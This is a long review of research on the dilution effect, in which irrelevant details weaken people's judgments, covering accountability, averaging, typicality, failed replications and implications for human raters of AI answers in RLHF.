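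Giving auditors a procedure to follow can make irrelevant details sway them more. In Wood's experiment, 140 audit seniors averaging about three years' experience assessed the risk of fraud at a fictitious publisher of college textbooks. Irrelevant details diluted the assessments of those who used a checklist of warning signs more than the assessments of those who relied on their own judgment. Wood thinks the checklist encouraged them to compare the company with a typical fraudulent firm. An irrelevant fact, such as which days employees get off, then seems to count against fraud because it is not on the list.

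Perry instead tried a reminder, showing excerpts from official auditing standards to some of the 149 auditors and other accountants in an online survey. Irrelevant information lowered high estimates of risk and raised low ones, as in other dilution experiments, and the excerpts did not reliably reduce this effect. Reminding auditors how to do the job properly does not seem to be enough to prevent it.

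### Answering for the method or for the result

Judging people by whether they followed a checklist, as organisations often do, is a kind of process accountability, which means having to justify how one reached a judgment. Outcome accountability means having to answer for whether the judgment proved correct. Sluga notes that researchers use "outcome accountability" in two ways. In some experiments people have to write a report defending their result, while in others they explain nothing and only the result counts. The distinction may matter for dilution, because people who don't have to explain their judgment don't need to justify ignoring Robert's tennis.

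One argument for judging people by their methods rather than their results is that a sound forecast can fail through bad luck. Another is that people manipulate measures of success. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of managers at the food company H. J. Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings had risen since the previous year. They changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. But people can fake good methods too, and trying to look rigorous can take effort away from the question itself.

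Most researchers on judgment have favoured process accountability, according to *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, for example, compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, which adds pressure but gives no guidance. Chang and colleagues suspected that this preference came from short laboratory tasks with known best methods. They compared the two kinds of accountability over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency.

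Researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people to be accountable for process, for outcomes or for both equally. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They gave probabilities and written reasons, and could change their forecasts until each question closed. Everyone first received 90 minutes of training in forecasting methods, such as checking how often similar events had happened.

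Chang and colleagues measured errors with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Someone who gave a probability of 75% to the correct one of two answers would score:

$$(1 - 0.75)^2 + (0 - 0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

A perfect forecast scores 0, a fifty-fifty guess scores 0.5, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 2. The table shows how accurate each group was when the researchers averaged its members' forecasts. It includes a separate group that was not accountable for anything.

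| Accountability | Basis of evaluation | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Hybrid | Accuracy and method | 0.30 |
| Process | Method | 0.33 |
| None | None | 0.41 |

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not randomly assign people to the group without accountability, so the gap between 0.41 and 0.28 may not be due to accountability alone. Members of that group also received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably doesn't explain their poor result, because untrained people who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.27, but the lack of feedback might.

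The comparison between outcome and process accountability is sounder. The outcome group was more accurate, and its lead grew during the tournament. When the researchers compared individual forecasters instead of group averages, however, the difference was only about 0.02 and appeared on just one of two accuracy measures. On early questions, individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate.

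The groups also received different feedback. People who answered for outcomes got an accuracy score each time one of their questions closed, about three times a month. People who answered for process could see how their questions had turned out, but got a detailed breakdown of their accuracy only after the tournament. Better feedback may therefore explain some of the outcome group's growing lead. About 20% of the process group also dropped out, compared with about 15% of the outcome group, so the two groups were no longer quite comparable by the end.

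The way the researchers scored people's methods may also partly explain the result. Half of the score came from other forecasters, who rated how useful the written reasons were and how well they applied the training. The other half counted forecasts, links, comments and clicks on news stories, because people who did more of these things had been more accurate in previous years. The forecasters did not know exactly what the researchers were counting. But a habit common among good forecasters does not necessarily improve the forecasts of someone who adopts it to earn a higher score. This kind of scoring also rewards people for gathering more information, but not for deciding that some of it is useless.

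Process accountability did make people more persuasive. When other forecasters read the process group's reasons, they changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's reasons. Most of these changes were improvements, but the process group's reasons did not lead to bigger improvements than the outcome group's. Having to explain a judgment may teach people to explain well without improving the judgment.

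### Better accuracy does not show less dilution

*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* summarises 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. But the effect of accountability on one bias is a poor guide to its effect on another, and some well-known effects may not be reliable. For example, Sluga cites a failed attempt to replicate the finding that people who are held accountable put more money into failing investments.

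Only experiments that compare judgments with and without useless information can show what accountability does to dilution. Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, the two auditing experiments from 1997 and the one by Favere-Marchesi and Pincus all made this comparison, with conflicting results. In the forecasting tournament, participants looked for their own evidence, and nobody gave useless facts to only some of them. The outcome group may have been better at ignoring irrelevant news or at something else, such as updating its forecasts at the right time.

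Accuracy scores cannot show whether accountability reduces the influence of irrelevant details, because a more moderate forecast may be better or worse than the original. Suppose a forecaster reads some useless details and lowers her estimate from 90% to 70%. If the true chance is 90%, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.18 to 0.26 (lower is better). If the true chance is only 70%, her original estimate was overconfident, and her expected score improves from 0.50 to 0.42. A forecasting tournament would then rank her higher, even though the useless details swayed her just as much.

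## Explanations that need no conversation, and attempts to repeat the effect

The conversational explanation is that irrelevant details weaken people's judgments because people think somebody chose the details for a reason. If that were the only cause, details that nobody chose should have no effect. Other explanations don't depend on where the details came from. Manoel reviews the main ones: averaging, resemblance to a typical case, and a one-sided way of testing hypotheses. Researchers have looked for this weakening, called dilution, with coloured beads, photographs of faces and the records of real audits.

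### Averaging useful and useless facts

People may combine facts about Robert much as a teacher combines marks. Each fact suggests a grade and has a weight, and the prediction is the weighted average. Suppose his 31 hours of study suggest 3.6 and have a weight of 4, while each of four useless facts suggests only the university's average of 3.0 and has a weight of 1. The prediction is then

$$\frac{4 \times 3.6 + 4 \times 3.0}{4 + 4} = 3.3$$

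People can reason like this without believing that tennis harms grades. They only have to give the tennis some weight, and the same calculation raises the prediction for the idle Robert from 2.4 to 2.7. Averaging therefore explains why both predictions move toward the middle, while the conversational explanation needs extra assumptions to do this. Averaging also predicts that dilution depends on how many useless facts people read and how much weight they give each one, regardless of who supplied them. The two explanations can be combined, since readers may give the tennis more weight if they think somebody mentioned it on purpose.

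The clearest support for averaging comes from tasks with beads. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, describe an early experiment by James Shanteau. The experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, putting each bead back before drawing the next. One box held 70% white beads and 30% red, and the other held the reverse. After every two beads, participants estimated the probability that the beads were coming from the mostly white box.

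The first two beads were white, which makes the odds (70/30)², or 5.44 to 1, in favour of the mostly white box. Each of the next two pairs had one white bead and one red. Such a pair is equally likely from either box, so the correct answer stays the same. The table shows the correct answers, the participants' average answers and the answers from a simple averaging model.

| Beads drawn so far | Correct answer | Average answer | Averaging model |
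|---|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 84.5% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 84.5% | 64.0% | 63.9% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 84.5% | 60.6% | 60.9% |

In this model, people average the beads they see with a starting opinion of 50%, which is weighted as 3.2 beads. A white bead counts as 100% and a red bead as 0%. After two white beads, the average is (3.2 × 50 + 2 × 100) ÷ 5.2, or 69.2%. The weight of 3.2 was chosen to fit the first answer, but the other two predictions follow from it and are within 0.3 percentage points of what people said.

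Such a close fit doesn't show what the participants were thinking. The same calculation would sensibly estimate the share of white beads in a box with unknown contents. Someone who expects about half the beads to be white, and then sees four white beads out of six, might well guess that 61% of the beads in the box are white. Participants may have unintentionally answered that question instead of the one about which box it was.

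Resemblance to a typical case explains these answers poorly. A sample that is two-thirds white beads looks more like a box that is 70% white than an all-white sample does, so people who judged by resemblance should have become more confident as the red beads appeared.

An assumption of relevance is also a poor explanation, because nobody picks the beads in a random draw. The experimenter's request for a new estimate after each pair could have suggested to participants that the estimate ought to change, just as the students in the experiments by Schwarz and colleagues took whatever varied as a hint, but this doesn't explain why the estimates fell both times. Troutman and Shanteau also found weaker judgments after uninformative samples, in *Inferences Based on Non-diagnostic Information* (1977), four years before Nisbett and his co-authors published their studies. Tetlock and Boettger acknowledge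 that work as an important precursor from outside social psychology.

Simple averaging has trouble explaining why some useless facts dilute more than others. Fein and Hilton asked people about their intentions to vote for a political candidate and compared these with their attitudes toward the candidate's party. Useless facts about the candidate weakened the connection between the two, especially if they were of a kind that is usually informative. An averaging model can accommodate this by giving such facts more weight, but it doesn't explain why people do so. The conversational explanation is that people can more easily imagine why someone would mention a fact of a kind that usually matters.

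### Faces in two halves

Hotaling and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which language played almost no part. Nineteen students saw the faces of two men, the heads of the Jones and Smith families, on either side of a computer-generated blend of the two, and decided which family the blended face belonged to. The researchers blended its top and bottom halves separately, so the top might look very much like Jones and the bottom only slightly like him. Students earned points for good performance, and the best performer won $20.

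A slight resemblance to Jones in the bottom half is still evidence for Jones, so it should add to a strong resemblance in the top half. The researchers showed the halves either in their normal positions or shifted sideways so that they no longer formed a face. The students combined the evidence less well and showed more dilution when the halves were shifted.

Hotaling and colleagues think people combine the parts of a normal face automatically and almost optimally, but have to combine separated parts deliberately, which encourages something like averaging. In their model, people repeatedly sample evidence from each half of the face until they have enough to decide.

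These students assumed that both halves mattered, and they were right, because even the weaker half was real evidence. But shifting the halves did not change who had supplied them or why, so a belief about the experimenter's reasons can't easily explain the extra dilution. The experiment shows that weak evidence can reduce the effect of strong evidence because of how people combine the two, but it does not show that completely useless facts do the same in a description of a person.

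### Resemblance to a typical case

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley attributed dilution to the representativeness heuristic, Kahneman and Tversky's term for judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. In one of Manoel's examples from the 1981 studies, people thought a man with a drinking problem and two missing fingers was less like a typical child abuser than a man with only the drinking problem.

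This habit causes errors because resemblance and evidence are different things. How far a detail should change someone's mind depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{good student})}{P(\text{detail} \mid \text{other student})}$$

A detail that doesn't help predict grades can still make someone seem more or less like a typical good student. If one in a thousand good students has missing fingers, and so does one in a thousand other students, the ratio of the two rates is 1 and missing fingers don't help predict grades. The same is true of carrying a backpack if 90% of both groups do it. But missing fingers make someone seem less like a typical good student, while a backpack makes him seem slightly more like one, because resemblance depends only on how common the detail is among good students.

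If people judge by resemblance, useless details should weaken a judgment only when they are untypical. In two experiments, Peters and Rothbart (*Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, 2000) found that useless details could weaken people's predictions, strengthen them or leave them unchanged, depending on how typical the details were of the category. They argue that Nisbett and his co-authors found dilution because they happened to use details that made people look less typical.

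Averaging doesn't easily explain the strengthening, because if a backpack suggests an average grade, including it in an average can only bring a high prediction down. The explanation based on resemblance doesn't have this problem, and it can also explain why the same details diluted the predictions for both versions of Robert. A cheerful tennis player who has had several short romances doesn't closely resemble either a bookworm or a layabout.

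Peters and Rothbart's findings are less of a problem for the conversational explanation, which always lacked a reason why people would take a detail to point one way or the other. Typicality might supply it. People may use a detail because they assume it is relevant, and judge which way it points by whether it fits their idea of a serious student. A reader who assumes that the backpack matters could count it in his favour because it fits that idea. She could count the missing fingers against him if she assumes they matter but can't make them fit.

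To separate the two explanations, researchers could repeat the experiments but tell half the participants that a computer drew the details at random. If resemblance is enough, typical details should strengthen predictions and untypical ones should weaken them, whoever or whatever participants think chose the details. If people need a reason to use the details, both effects should shrink when participants think a computer chose them. Researchers would also have to check that the typical details were useless for prediction, because many things that are typical of good students, such as owning a lot of books, are less common among other students and so are evidence of good grades.

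### Looking only for confirmation

Suppose someone wants a toothpaste that fights cavities and reads a description that mentions fluoride, a striped tube and a flip-top cap. She checks whether each fact supports the claim that the toothpaste fights cavities. Only the fluoride does. She may count the stripes and the cap against the toothpaste because they don't support the claim, forgetting that they don't support the opposite claim either.

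Meyvis and Janiszewski (2002), in *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits*, proposed this explanation, which psychologists call biased hypothesis testing. They argue that consumers divide information into what confirms the benefit and what does not, and so group irrelevant facts with facts that contradict it. In their experiments, irrelevant information weakened people's belief that a product would provide a benefit, even after they had acknowledged that the information was irrelevant. The effect depended on whether people had the benefit in mind when they processed the information.

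Irrelevant details still diluted people's judgments after they had acknowledged that the details were irrelevant, which agrees with Kemmelmeier's finding that sorting useful facts from useless ones did not help. The same objection applies here, that people may suspect the writer of the description disagrees with them about what is relevant. That suspicion is particularly hard to rule out with product information, because shoppers know that sellers choose what to put on a package.

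It is harder to explain by averaging or resemblance why having the benefit in mind when reading matters. If a striped tube makes a toothpaste look less like a typical cavity fighter, it should do so whenever the shopper makes the comparison. The conversational explanation fits better, because a detail has to be relevant to something, and someone who reads a description with no question in mind has no particular purpose for it to serve. But she could still look back and wonder why the writer mentioned the stripes once somebody asked her about cavities, so the finding somewhat favours Meyvis and Janiszewski's own explanation.

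Their explanation makes a prediction that the others do not. If the description of the toothpaste is discouraging but the shopper is still checking whether it fights cavities, irrelevant facts should lower her opinion even further, because they fail to confirm that it does. In the grade task, however, useless facts raised predictions for Robert, who studied 3 hours a week. Biased hypothesis testing can explain this only if readers who learned his study hours began checking whether he was a bad student. They may have, since those hours strongly suggest that he was, but then the explanation depends on guessing which hypothesis people adopt.

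Shoppers can be right to count an irrelevant fact against a product. Suppose a randomly chosen fact about a toothpaste has a 40% chance of being encouraging if the toothpaste fights cavities, and a 20% chance if it does not. The chance of an unencouraging fact is then 60% in the first case and 80% in the second, so learning one should multiply the odds that the toothpaste fights cavities by 60/80, or 0.75. A shopper who was 90% sure should now be 87% sure, even if the fact has nothing to do with teeth, such as that the tube is striped.

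Researchers usually pretest whether a fact is informative by itself, which doesn't address this possibility. The shopper is learning that a chance to find better evidence has produced nothing. This inference resembles the one behind the weak evidence effect, but it doesn't require a speaker who chooses the best evidence, only that the additional facts could have been encouraging. In the bead task and in the detective story used by Albertazzi and colleagues, the useless evidence was equally likely whichever conclusion was true, so this inference couldn't justify weakening a judgment there.

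### When the judgment without details is the mistaken one

All of these explanations address the judgments people make when they see useless facts, but Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found the error in judgments made without them. Their five experiments used tasks with objectively correct answers. As usual, people gave less extreme judgments when they saw useless evidence along with useful evidence, but those judgments were fairly accurate. When people saw the useful evidence alone, they overestimated its strength.

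An earlier conference paper, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, reports the same pattern with simple visual stimuli. Participants judged likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. This let the researchers check each judgment against the right answer, whereas most earlier experiments could show only that one judgment was more extreme than another.

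Sanborn and colleagues' best explanation is that people fill in missing evidence in a biased way. Suppose an object has two parts and the visible part favours hypothesis A by 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. Nothing is known about the hidden part, so 75% is the right answer. But someone who imagines that the hidden part probably also favours A, say by 2 to 1, will answer as though the odds were 6 to 1, or 86%. When the hidden part appears and favours neither hypothesis, the answer drops to 75%, which looks like dilution but corrects the earlier overestimate.

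People may do something similar with Robert. Those who learn only that he studies 31 hours a week might imagine that he also enjoys his courses, goes to every lecture and hands in his essays early. Those who also read about his tennis and his romances would be less likely to imagine these things. If so, the useless facts would be improving their predictions, which would fit Ruscio's finding that undiluted predictions tend to be too extreme.

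The conversational explanation might account for the filling in. Under Grice's maxim of quantity, listeners expect to be given as much information as they need, so a participant who is told only Robert's study hours may conclude that the experimenter thinks those hours are enough to judge by. If so, conversational norms affect the participants who get no useless facts, and experimenters should warn those participants that they are seeing only part of the file. This is speculation, and it seems to fit a description of a student better than shapes on a screen.

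Overestimating the useful evidence can't be the whole explanation of dilution. In the bead task, people who had seen two white beads gave an average answer of 69.3%, already well below the correct 84.5%, and the useless beads moved them further from it. People made a similar mistake with the detective story, abandoning conclusions that the earlier clues had justified. "Dilution" may therefore cover at least two processes, one in which useless evidence corrects an exaggerated judgment and one in which it makes a judgment worse.

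The idea is also hard to apply to the people in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment who expected an interview. When given only study hours, they made predictions just slightly more extreme than the confidential group's, so they don't seem to have filled in much more. Accountability mostly changed how people responded to the useless facts.

### Audits and interviews

Kemmelmeier pointed to audits as a case in which nobody vouches for the details. Waller and Zimbelman (2003), in *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, used archival data to extend the research on dilution from the laboratory to the field. According to Eilifsen and colleagues, the judgments concerned the risk of significant errors in what a company's customers owed it.

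The judgments auditors make at work have an obvious advantage as evidence, because no psychologist has planted irrelevant facts in them. But auditors follow their firm's procedures when deciding what to look for, and putting an item on an official form implies that it matters. Even an auditor who completely distrusts the client can still trust that the items on the form are relevant.

Field data also make it harder to tell what caused a moderate judgment. In an experiment, researchers randomly decide who reads useless facts, but in real audits, the files with the most irrelevant material may belong to large or complicated companies, for which a moderate estimate of risk may be correct. Waller and Zimbelman's work suggests that dilution also occurs outside invented cases, but it is weaker evidence that dilution occurs when people don't assume the information they receive is relevant.

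Eilifsen and colleagues have better evidence that something besides that assumption affects auditors. In two experiments, irrelevant facts diluted auditors' estimates of fraud less when the auditors worked with frequencies (numbers of companies) than with probabilities. The difference was clearest when the irrelevant facts made the company look good. The researchers suggest that frequencies are easier to work with, which leaves people more mental capacity to screen out distractions.

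The conversational explanation does not predict this result, because changing from probabilities to frequencies gives an auditor no new reason to think that a fact is irrelevant. But the result does not refute the explanation, since some dilution remained. The auditors first judged the relevant evidence, then received irrelevant facts and had to judge again. Like the repeated questions in the bead task, this procedure could suggest that the second answer should differ from the first.

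Outside the laboratory, job and university interviews produce a lot of irrelevant information. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) had 76 Carnegie Mellon students interview a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predict that student's grade average for one semester. Before predicting, the interviewers were told the student's previous average and that it was the best statistical predictor. Afterwards, 68 of them made the same kind of prediction for a student they had not met.

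The predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.31 with an interview and 0.61 without one. Repeating each student's previous average would have given 0.65. Without an interview, predictions rose by 0.51 grade points for every extra point in the student's real average, but with an interview they rose by only 0.23. The interviewers therefore distinguished less between good and bad students, as people in dilution experiments do.

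In one version, the interviewee secretly gave random answers for the second half of the interview, answering yes if the last two words of a question began with letters from the same half of the alphabet and no otherwise. None of the interviews broke down. Interviewers who received these answers found the interview at least as informative as the others did, rating its usefulness at 3.31 out of 4, compared with 3.00 for those who asked the same kinds of question and received true answers.

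Interviewers had been told which fact mattered most, and they chose their own questions, so no experimenter had picked the details. But an interview is itself a conversation. The interviewer presumably thinks that her questions are relevant and that the other person is answering in good faith, so she has good reason to use the answers. She doesn't know that some of them are random. Dana and colleagues accept that participants may also have felt obliged to use an interview that took up most of the session, but add that real interviewers are under the same pressure.

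The difference between 0.31 and 0.61 is also less reliable than it looks, because it comes from just seven semester averages belonging to five students. In a second study, 64 people watched recorded interviews with eight other students, and their predictions were about as accurate with an interview (0.28) as without one (0.26). Interviews did not reduce accuracy in that study, mainly because the predictions made without them were much less accurate than in the first.

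When the researchers described the experiment to 169 other students and asked which kind of interview would help them predict best, 57% preferred an interview with random answers to no interview. People who think this way will use whatever they hear because they expect it to help, and they may do so without any opinion about why anyone said it.

### A large replication that found nothing

Tetlock and Boettger wrote in 1989 that earlier studies had established the dilution effect as replicable. Highhouse and colleagues tested this with the grade task. They registered their plan before collecting the data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Their 796 participants predicted a student's grades from information that suggested a high or low average, and some also read useless facts, such as the student's description of himself as cheerful. The useless facts did not dilute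 the predictions.

Highhouse and colleagues used much the same task as Tetlock and Boettger, including the detail about cheerfulness. The main differences were that they had almost 20 times as many participants as Tetlock and Boettger's comparison of confidential answers, and that they used stimulus sampling, testing a variety of facts so that the result doesn't depend on the peculiarities of a few.

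The replication was large enough to detect an effect much smaller than the original one. A calculation from Tetlock and Boettger's published test of accountability suggests that useless facts moved confidential predictions by roughly one standard deviation of people's scores, which is very large for psychology. If Highhouse and colleagues gave useless facts to half their participants, they had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. They would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.4, which is near the lowest plausible value given the 1989 data.

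Small experiments can exaggerate an effect even when nobody does anything wrong. With 20 people in each of two groups, a difference has to be at least about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.2, most experiments of that size would find nothing significant, and any that did would overstate the effect at least threefold. If journals published mainly the significant results, readers would think the effect was large and reliable.

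The variety of facts may be another reason for the different results. If Peters and Rothbart are right, some useless facts weaken predictions and others strengthen them, so the average effect across many facts could be near zero. The original finding would still be accurate for a particular set of facts, but it would not show that useless information generally weakens judgments, as psychologists have usually claimed. Highhouse and colleagues conclude that dilution is less robust than others have claimed and that its importance for selecting employees or students is unclear.

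### Dilution in moral judgments

*The Moral Dilution Effect*, by Cillian McHugh and Eric Igou, is the best recent evidence on the other side. They found that useless details diluted judgments of both good and bad characters. They considered whether such details soften condemnation by making a wrongdoer seem more human, but found that this did not explain the effect. It also would not easily explain why the details made people think less of those who had behaved well.

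| Study | What people judged | People | Dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock and Boettger, confidential answers | Grades | 40 | Yes, about 1 standard deviation |
| Highhouse and colleagues | Grades | 796 | None found |
| McHugh and Igou | Moral character | 2,535 in four studies | Yes, more robust for bad characters |
| Perry | Risk in audits | 149 | Yes, for both high and low risk |

The large studies may disagree because the tasks differ. A grade average is a definite number, and students know much about what affects it, so they may easily see that cheerfulness is irrelevant. Moral character is vaguer, and people judge it by forming a general impression, which a person's hobbies and habits may naturally influence. Resemblance to a typical villain also seems likely to affect judgments more than resemblance to a typical student with a 3.6 average.

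The disagreement could also be partly due to chance. If useless details weakened judgments of every kind by only 0.1 standard deviations, and half the participants in each case read such details, the grade study would have had about a 30% chance of detecting the effect, and the moral studies together about a 70% chance. It would then be unsurprising to find an effect for morals but not for grades. But an effect that small would be a tenth of the one in the 1989 experiment, and it would rarely matter in practice.

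McHugh and Igou based their prediction on resemblance to a typical case. Igou had previously defended the conversational explanation in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*. Both explanations can be right, since an effect can have two causes, but he did not need the conversational one to predict where else dilution would appear.

### What the failed replication means for the causes

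Researchers cannot find out why useless facts weaken grade predictions unless the facts do weaken them. Several arguments about the cause depend on dilution disappearing under some condition, such as after a warning or when the details are typical. If dilution appears in some experiments and not in others for no known reason, its absence after a warning is much less informative, because it might have been absent anyway. Researchers need large experiments that reliably produce dilution in one group and remove it in another.

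This problem affects every explanation. Peters and Rothbart's two experiments, Kemmelmeier's sorting experiments and the warning used by Igou and Bless all date from a time when psychologists took the basic effect for granted. A meta-analysis such as Kemmelmeier's combines data from more people, but it can't make up for failed experiments that researchers never published.

The replication is most damaging to the simplest form of averaging, which predicts dilution whenever people give useless facts any weight. It also somewhat weakens the conversational explanation. According to this explanation, participants should have assumed that cheerfulness mattered and used it, because the facts came from researchers who had asked them a question. A defender could say that people now expect psychologists to include irrelevant facts as a trick, but this claim would need independent evidence. Resemblance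 can explain the result more easily, because its predictions depend on which details people read. That flexibility is an advantage only if researchers measure how typical the details are beforehand.

Dilution in the bead task and the detective story does not depend on Robert, and neither does the weaker evidence from Madsen and colleagues' trial. The tasks with known probabilities also let researchers identify who made a mistake. They are the least like an ordinary conversation, so the best evidence that useless information can weaken a justified belief comes from tasks where the conversational explanation is least natural.

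The failed replication leaves open whether accountability magnifies a bias that people already have, as Tetlock and Boettger described it, or creates the bias. The 1989 experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities. If people who answer confidentially show little or no dilution in the grade task, announcing an interview may create the bias by giving them a reason to use facts they would otherwise ignore. An experiment as large as Highhouse and colleagues', with half the participants expecting an interview, could settle the question.

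## What this implies for people told to assess AI answers thoroughly

People who rate AI chatbots' answers have much the same task as Tetlock and Boettger's accountable group. They read a text that may contain irrelevant material, score it and justify the score to someone they don't know. Their scores also matter more than guesses about Robert's grades, because AI companies use the scores to train models.

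*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same request, or score a single answer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

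Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published a set of such comparisons for the chip company Nvidia in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions judged over 40,000 pairs of answers, with three to five raters for each pair. They marked one answer as slightly better, better or much better than the other. The researchers averaged the three ratings that agreed most. If the average rounded to zero, they did not use the pair to train reward models, so a pair can be excluded from training if raters hedge enough.

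### What the instructions ask for

Wang and colleagues' guidelines also had raters score each answer separately, from 1 to 5, on qualities such as correctness, clarity and helpfulness. Raters had to justify each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and were told to "Be as detailed as possible, within the length bounds." They explained their preference between the two answers in another sentence or two.

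Other researchers make similar demands. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) paid raters $1 for a three- or four-minute task and warned that "submissions lacking sufficient detail or care cannot be accepted". The guidelines in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, tell raters to "carefully read" both answers and write two or three sentences on each of five criteria, or at least ten sentences per comparison. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), on how AI agents handle personal information, an AI model checks whether each rater's explanation supports the answer the rater chose.

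These raters know before they start reading that they will have to give reasons, as the accountable participants did in 1989. But their instructions may also list irrelevance as a fault. Wang and colleagues' form has a box for "Contains irrelevant information", and an answer should get the top helpfulness score only if it contains nothing unnecessary. Length alone should rarely affect the preference.

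### How well the laboratory experiments fit

In the laboratory, the experimenter included useless details about a third person, which implied that they were relevant. In a rating task, an AI model adds the useless details, and they are part of the answer being judged. The rater has less reason to assume they are relevant, since part of her job is to find the model's mistakes. If the conversational explanation is right, they should therefore sway her less than they would a laboratory participant, unless she assumes relevance out of habit.

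Having to give reasons may also affect raters differently from Tetlock and Boettger's participants, who had no approved way to ignore the detail about tennis. A rater can tick a box and write that half the answer is irrelevant. If people use useless facts mainly because they can't justify ignoring them, as Mercier suggested, instructions that let raters dismiss them solve the problem. Accountability might then make raters harsher about padding instead of more easily swayed by it. But a rater who must write at least 50 words about an answer with one obvious error needs something else to discuss, and can use the padding.

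Robert's grades were also hidden from participants, who had to infer them from clues. Raters can often check an answer directly, and Wang and colleagues let theirs use search engines. A rater who has confirmed that an answer names the wrong winner of a football tournament doesn't need other clues. Raters are more like the laboratory participants when they can't easily check an answer, as with a long report on an unfamiliar subject. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant, particularly when the question is ambiguous or involves values. Padding seems most likely to affect preferences formed this way.

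Padding is a real fault, so raters who lower a good answer's score for it may just be following their instructions. To identify dilution, researchers also need to see how padding affects the scores of bad answers.

| What raters do | Padded good answer | Padded bad answer | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute their judgments | Score falls | Score rises | Narrows |
| Prefer long answers generally | Score rises | Score rises | Need not change |
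| Penalise irrelevance | Score falls | Score falls | Need not change |

The gap can narrow for other reasons too. For example, a preference for length can raise the score of a bad answer but not of one that already has top marks. Researchers would therefore do best to use answers that are clearly good or bad but not at the ends of the scale.

### What dilution could cost: an illustration

Suppose two answers deserve 6 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and both contain padding. Suppose also that padding moves scores toward the midpoint of 4 by the same percentages as in the 1989 grade task, which were 45% for people who answered confidentially and 82% for those who expected an interview. Nobody has shown that these figures apply to raters, so the example is only an illustration.

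Each score also contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of √2, and the chance that a rater puts the answers in the right order is

$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value.

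| Distance from midpoint lost | Good answer | Bad answer | Gap | Right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 4 | 99.8% |
| 45% | 5.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 94% |
| 82% | 4.36 | 3.64 | 0.72 | 69% |

A reward model trained on these choices would learn much less about the difference. In the standard method, which Bharadwaj and colleagues describe, the model gives the two answers rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ so that

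$$P(\text{raters prefer answer 1}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

To match the percentages in the table, the rewards would have to differ by about 6 without dilution, 2.8 with moderate dilution and 0.8 with severe dilution.

Adding raters would help if their errors were independent. In the severe case, averaging nine people's scores would then bring the chance of the right order back to about 94%. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that people who share working conditions may make similar errors. Majority verdicts can also be fragile. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority's view of whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

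The example assumes that padding narrows the gap but leaves the errors as large as before. If padding shrank the errors in the same proportion, raters would rank the answers correctly as often as without padding. The narrower gap would then matter only to developers who use the size of the difference as well as its direction.

Dilution alone cannot make a bad answer score higher than a good one, because each stays on its own side of the midpoint. But it can reverse the order of two good answers. If a padded answer should score 6 and a plain one 5, severe dilution lowers the padded one to 4.36, below the plain one. Padding raises the scores of bad answers, so a padded answer that should score 2 rises to 3.64, above a plain one that should score 3. Models trained on such ratings would learn to avoid padding good answers and to pad bad ones, whereas a general preference for length would teach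 them to pad everything.

### What studies of human raters show

No published experiment appears to vary both whether raters must justify their scores and whether the answers contain padding. Existing studies vary one or the other.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used an AI model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, more flattering, vaguer, heavier in jargon or formatted as lists. For each of these five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers and could call a tie. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with being chosen, so people slightly disliked these changes. For a strong reward model, the correlation was +0.36.

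Raters who had to justify their choices were not swayed by such features, which is encouraging. But all the raters had to give reasons, so the comparison can't show whether doing so helped. Asking raters to choose between a plain answer and a longer version of it also can't show whether padding brings the ratings of good and bad answers closer together. And the longer versions did not always add only padding. In the published example, the longer version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise adds advice to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day.

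In ordinary comparisons, people often prefer longer answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the rejected ones, though longer answers were not necessarily safer. This looks like a general preference for length, which would raise the scores of good and bad answers alike. Researchers need controlled rewrites to test this, because the longer of two naturally written answers may contain more useful information as well as more padding.

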